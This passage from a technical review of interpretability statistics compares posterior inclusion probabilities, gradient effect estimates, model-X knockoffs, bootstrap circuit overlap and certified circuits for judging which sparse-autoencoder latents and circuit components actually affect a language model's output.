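This test keeps the network's actual misfit in the data, which simulated normal noise would not. But the planted effects are the same on every prompt and don't interact with anything, so the test would miss the problem with 20 prompts. Varying each planted effect between prompts about as much as measured effects vary would expose it. A stricter version would plant the effect inside the network by adding an artificial component that writes a fixed vector into one layer when its switch is on. The researcher would measure the component's true average effect with a very large separate set of runs, then see what PIP it gets in a study of typical size.

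### Association and use

A regression on recorded SAE activations takes less computation than an ablation study, but the resulting PIP measures association. Suppose two latents always have the same activation and the model uses only the second. If only the first is a candidate predictor in the regression, it gets a PIP near 1, although ablating it would change nothing.

Guo and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Natural prompts move a network's activations only in certain directions, and an ablation may move them in other directions. Two networks can then give identical outputs on every natural prompt but respond in opposite ways to the ablation. No correlation, p-value, PIP or other statistic computed from activations and outputs alone can distinguish them. The proof does not apply to edits that stay within the variation seen in the data. In their experiments, which compared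 at most 11 prompts at a time, almost all of a typical edit lay outside that variation.

They then measured how much this matters in four models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama-3.1-8B), each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals, completing patterns and simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to test them. For each latent, they compared a regression coefficient with the effect of actually editing the latent, which they approximated by

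$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

Here $H$ is the vector of activations, $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the edit makes to it, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the gradient of the output. Computing $\alpha$ takes one backward pass per prompt.

A small push along a latent's direction at the last token had a median effect of only 2.8 to 4.6 percent of the regression coefficient. If sampling noise alone had caused the gap between the effect and the coefficient, the median would have been about 7 to 23 percent. In tests that ablated single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases where there was one, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the regression. These figures count predictions of no change as errors. The regression made many such predictions because it used only the last token, and some latents fire only earlier in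 the prompt.

The methods also ranked the latents differently. In 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues checked which methods gave the top rank to the latent with the largest measured response to a strong push. The gradient did so 16 times, the original selection method three times and the regression coefficient once. But the gradient is only a local approximation, and it became unreliable for most latents from the original selection when the push was five times the latent's maximum activation.

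The gap arises partly because latents are correlated, so a latent's regression coefficient also reflects whatever tends to change along with it. In a joint regression, correlations with other latents' directions would multiply the variance of a typical coefficient by about 80 to 140, by a rough lower estimate. PIPs from such data would not reliably separate near-substitutes, a problem that also occurs with neighboring genetic variants.

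In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that predict wrong answers in two Gemma 3 models, using eight multiple-choice data sets. They excluded latents that seemed to track the answer's letter, the prompt's format or the topic, and edited 55 of the remaining ones. As a control, they made the same edits to randomly chosen active latents. Editing a selected latent throughout the question or the answer options shifted the model's preference between the right answer and the best wrong one by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for a random latent. At the last token, the shift was smaller for selected latents (0.154) than for random ones (0.237).

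Edits to the question or options corrected a wrong answer in 35 of 41,280 cases with the selected latents and in 8 of 28,545 with the random ones. The difference is probably real, but with so few corrections, a latent's ability to predict errors is evidently poor evidence that it causes them.

Even a perfect match between a latent and a concept doesn't show that the latent has any effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to compress 32 known features into eight numbers, and it learned to represent 22 of them. Bal then trained SAEs on the network and found the latent whose direction best matched each feature. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. The same was true of two of the 22 in a well-trained SAE, and of one of seven in an SAE for GPT-2-small.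 Seven latents are too few to estimate a rate, and toy networks may not be representative.

Bal also found that ablating some latents had exactly zero effect, but adding to them still selectively changed the intended feature. An ablation PIP for such a latent would correctly be near zero, but it wouldn't show that the latent is useless for steering the model.

These studies did not compute PIPs, but Guo and colleagues' proof applies to any PIP based on activations alone. Such a PIP can still help to choose which components to test by ablation. The gradient estimate, averaged over many prompts, might also work as data for a spike-and-slab analysis if the edits are small enough for the estimate to be accurate.

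### Other ways to decide

Model-X knockoffs limit the false discovery rate without a prior on effect sizes. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to SAE latents. The method creates an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection to the outcome beyond what the real latents explain. A lasso then fits the real latents and the knockoffs together. Each latent's statistic $W_j$ is the absolute size of its own coefficient minus that of its knockoff. If a latent is irrelevant, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative values estimates the number of false positives among the large positive ones. The method selects every latent with $W_j \geq t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

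$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{W_j \geq t\}} \leq q,$$

where $q$ is the target false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 movie reviews. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation from an SAE with 32,768. At a target of 10 percent, the method selected 129 of the 512. The guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of the latents, which Enkhbayar approximated with a normal distribution. That approximation is questionable because many SAE latents are zero on most inputs.

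This study used the reviews' sentiment labels as the outcome, not Pythia's output, so the result can't show which latents the model uses, only which ones carry information about sentiment. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75 percent of the latents are noise or spurious. This doesn't follow, because knockoffs limit false positives but not missed effects. The lasso penalty is the setting most like a slab. If it is too strong, a weak latent and its knockoff both get coefficients of zero, and the method can't select the latent.

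Another approach is to repeat the whole search on resampled data. For each task, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, sampling with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. On average, two circuits for the same task shared 56 percent of their combined connections. Changing the search settings while keeping the data fixed could reduce the overlap further. In one Llama model, a circuit found with different settings and a reference circuit shared under 9 percent of their combined connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring at least 80 percent overlap between bootstrap circuits before calling a circuit stable.

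They also describe the set of bootstrap circuits as a first approximation to a probability distribution over circuits. But like the frequencies in *CIRCUS*, the share of samples that include a component is not a PIP. It guarantees nothing about real effects, and the cutoff on the scores takes the place of the slab.

*Certified Circuits* turns this kind of frequency into a guarantee. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each example in the data set with a fixed probability, rerun the search, and repeat this 1,000 times. In their image experiments, they include a component if it appears in more than 95 percent of the searches, exclude it if it is absent from more than 95 percent, and otherwise leave it undecided. With 99.9 percent confidence, a decision to include or exclude would stay the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

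$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor,$$

$\tau$ is the required frequency and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the deletion probability. With the image settings, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the guarantee covers a single change. Covering five changes would require deleting about 89 percent of the examples each time.

On ImageNet photographs, the certified circuits reached 95 percent accuracy with about a third of the network's components, while ordinary circuits reached 83 percent with 70 percent of the components. These tests show that the circuits as a whole are sufficient for the task, but the certificate itself covers only stability. If the underlying search ranks neurons by activation, the method could certify a neuron that always fires on crocodiles but has no influence on the answer.

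The next table shows the results of all four methods for one component with an estimated effect of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.07. These results assume that the component's knockoff has a coefficient of zero and that the certified search keeps components with estimates above 0.1.

| Method | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| PIP, even prior odds | $c = 1$: 0.79 | $c = 100$: 0.28 |
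| Knockoffs | Lasso penalty 0.05: $W = 0.15$ | Lasso penalty 0.25: $W = 0$, never selected |
| Share of bootstrap samples | Cutoff 0.1: 0.92 | Cutoff 0.3: 0.08 |
| Certification, $\tau = 0.95$ | 20 percent deleted: included | 60 percent deleted: undecided |

Certification with 20 percent deleted includes the component, but $r$ is then zero, so the guarantee covers no changes to the data. In each row, changing the analyst's setting changes the result on the same data. A slab at least makes the assumption about effect sizes explicit.

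Better measurement can remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, introduce a more accurate way to score connections. They prove that when a network's output is a sum of separate branches, their score ranks the branches by how much overwriting each one changes the output. The standard score doesn't always do this. In tests on four models, circuits from different samples of the same data overlapped at least as much with the new score as with the standard one, and often more. The researcher still has to choose how many connections to keep.

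But Wu and colleagues also found variation that better scoring can't remove. They scored each of 1,000 prompts for the same grammar task separately in GPT-2-small, and the prompt templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. The model apparently uses a different circuit for each group, so when the bootstrap and the certificate are applied to a mixture of templates, they describe the stability of an average over both groups.

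A PIP has the same limitation. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.2 on one template and none on another. Its average effect in an equal mixture of the two is 0.1. If the estimate matches that average, the head's PIP after 200 runs is 0.16, compared with 0.79 on the first template alone.
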